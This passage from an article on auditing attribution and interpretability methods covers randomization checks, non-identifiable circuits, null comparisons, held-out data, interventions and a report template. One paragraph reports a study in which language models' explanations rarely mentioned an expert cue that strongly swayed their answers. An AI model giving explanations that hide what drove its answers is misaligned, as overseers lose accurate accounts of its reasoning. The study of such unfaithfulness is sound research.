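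The usual check for attribution is whether the scores change substantially when the model's weights are replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation, a once-popular way to make heatmaps, fails this check, so its heatmaps depend too little on what the model has learned. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) ran the check on a weather model with five sets of random weights. It also compared each map of scores with the input, since a map that copies the input can look convincing. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that passes could still use an irrelevant baseline.

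### What a randomized network cannot expose

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. A randomized network helps with some of them.

| Failure | Example | Does a randomized network expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Rankings that change with the background sample | Partly: it catches lucky finds from a large search, but only repeated runs measure the variation |
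| Poor fit | A linear formula for a rule that depends on combinations | No: the explanation's remaining error shows it |
| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits that reproduce the behaviour equally well | No: both can beat every randomized network |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Probe accuracy presented as proof that the model uses a concept | Often, if the information comes straight from the input; not if training added information that the model doesn't use |

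The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and gives a minimal example. Suppose two internal units, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the model outputs "yes" if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, as does a circuit with only B or one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. More data doesn't help either, since all three circuits match the model's output on every input.

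Intervening on the units does distinguish the circuits. If the input is "no" and the analyst forces A on, the model outputs "yes". The circuit with B alone predicts "no", so it is wrong. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, analysts usually don't know which interventions would separate the candidate circuits, so several may remain.

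Even the null used to judge an intervention can be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied language models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading a sentence saying that an expert favoured a certain wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, yet their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether a model still used this cue internally when it explained its answer, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted which option the expert favoured, and edited the activations along it.

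In the strongest case, the edit shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities more than an edit along a random direction with matching geometry did, in all three random seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the model might use it through a route the test didn't cover.

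A good null should match the real analysis in everything except what is being tested. For the product score, the auditor can use a model that returns only the second number. The first feature then gets zero credit under all five baselines, so the non-zero credits in the table are not an artefact of the method.

### Held-out data and interventions

A claim about a model should hold for inputs that the auditor didn't use to develop the claim. With the input (2, 3) and the baseline (1, 1), the first feature gets 2 and the second gets 3, the reverse of the result for (3, 2). So even with good reason to use only the baseline (1, 1), an auditor could not claim that the first feature matters most in general.

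A researcher using real data should divide the cases before starting. Eftekharizadeh used one set to build each method, another to settle the remaining design choices, and a third for a single final test. If researchers keep replacing methods that fail the final test until one passes, its success is poor evidence because they used the test to choose it.

Software can help enforce the rule. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, a fixed script opened each held-out set exactly once. In two of the three experiments, the script would open the set only if the written plan was on record and unmodified. The researchers amended the plan for the other experiment seven minutes after recording it, before any evaluation, and disclosed the change.

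An auditor can test the claim without dividing up credit by intervening on the features. Changing either number in (3, 2) alone changes the product, which confirms that both features can matter. Which matters more depends on the change. Adding 1 to the first number raises the product by 2, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 3. Raising either number by 10% raises the product by 10%. The auditor therefore also has to fix the size of the change in advance, preferably based on what changes could actually happen. For example, an applicant's income might rise by 5%, but their age can't fall.

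### A short report template

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and output, the features, the baseline, how the method treats missing features, the sampling or path, the method's mathematical guarantees, random seeds and error, a randomization check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would add how much error the best explanation leaves, whether the evidence supports only one explanation, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. The template below merges the two lists and adds entries for the claim and the alternatives.

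| Entry | Product score |
|---|---|
| Claim and what would refute it | "The first feature matters most"; fails if the second gets as much credit or more under any listed baseline |
| Model, output and input | The product of two numbers, at (3, 2) |
| Features | Two, ungrouped; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Main analysis | Exact Shapley values with baseline (0, 0): 3 and 3 |
| Alternatives | Four other baselines; who approved them and when |
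| Spread | First leads in two, second in two, one tie; the lead runs from −6 to +6 |
| What drives it | The baseline; integrated gradients gives the same scores |
| Null comparison | A model that ignores the first feature gives it 0 under all five baselines |
| Held-out input and intervention | Second leads at (2, 3) with baseline (1, 1); changing either number alone changes the product |
| Known weaknesses | Two inputs only; no stated user whose question would settle the baseline |
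| Conclusion | Both features can matter; no support for "the first matters most" |

For a real model, the entry on known weaknesses might be the most informative. In their sample report on a credit model with 14 columns, Sarpong and Commey use this entry to warn that the scores may understate the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio, because the two have a correlation of 0.71.

The reader should also see a few of the contrasting results. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people analyses by an AI agent and measured how far their beliefs moved. People who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme result than people who saw only that result, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses instead of three helped little more. The single result was deliberately extreme, so a typical one would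 mislead people less. But participants rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves, which is a good reason to include some.

### Costs and a version for small audits

The number of combinations grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) points out that five decisions with four options each make 1,024 analyses. Running the main analysis and every variant that changes just one decision takes only 16.

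| Step | Full version | Small audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, list and main analysis | Public plan that outside experts review | One dated page that a colleague checks |
| Alternatives | All 1,024 combinations | 16 analyses, one change at a time |
| Null comparison | 100 randomized networks | 20 randomized networks |
| Held-out data | Separate sets for building, choosing and testing | Half the cases, opened once |
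| Intervention | About 20,000 runs for a group of ten features | About 300 pairs that differ in one feature |
| Report | Every result, with code and prompts | The template, with three contrasting results |

The amount of computation each analysis needs also depends on the attribution method. Null comparisons need less than one might expect, because randomized networks need no training. Resampling the data to measure uncertainty can reuse stored activations.

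Changing one decision at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In the invented example with three decisions, this method would show that switching either of the first two changes accuracy by 5 points, but not that switching both leaves accuracy unchanged. An auditor with a moderate budget could instead run a sample of all the combinations. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes ways to estimate from such a sample how sensitive the results are to each decision, so that an analyst can stop once the estimates are good enough.

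If even 16 analyses are too many, the auditor should still write down the claim, test it with the one alternative choice most likely to refute it, and change the model's inputs directly to see how its output changes. For a loan model suspected of using postcodes, that could mean grouping the postcode columns, running SHAP with two baselines, and then changing the postcodes on 300 real applications.
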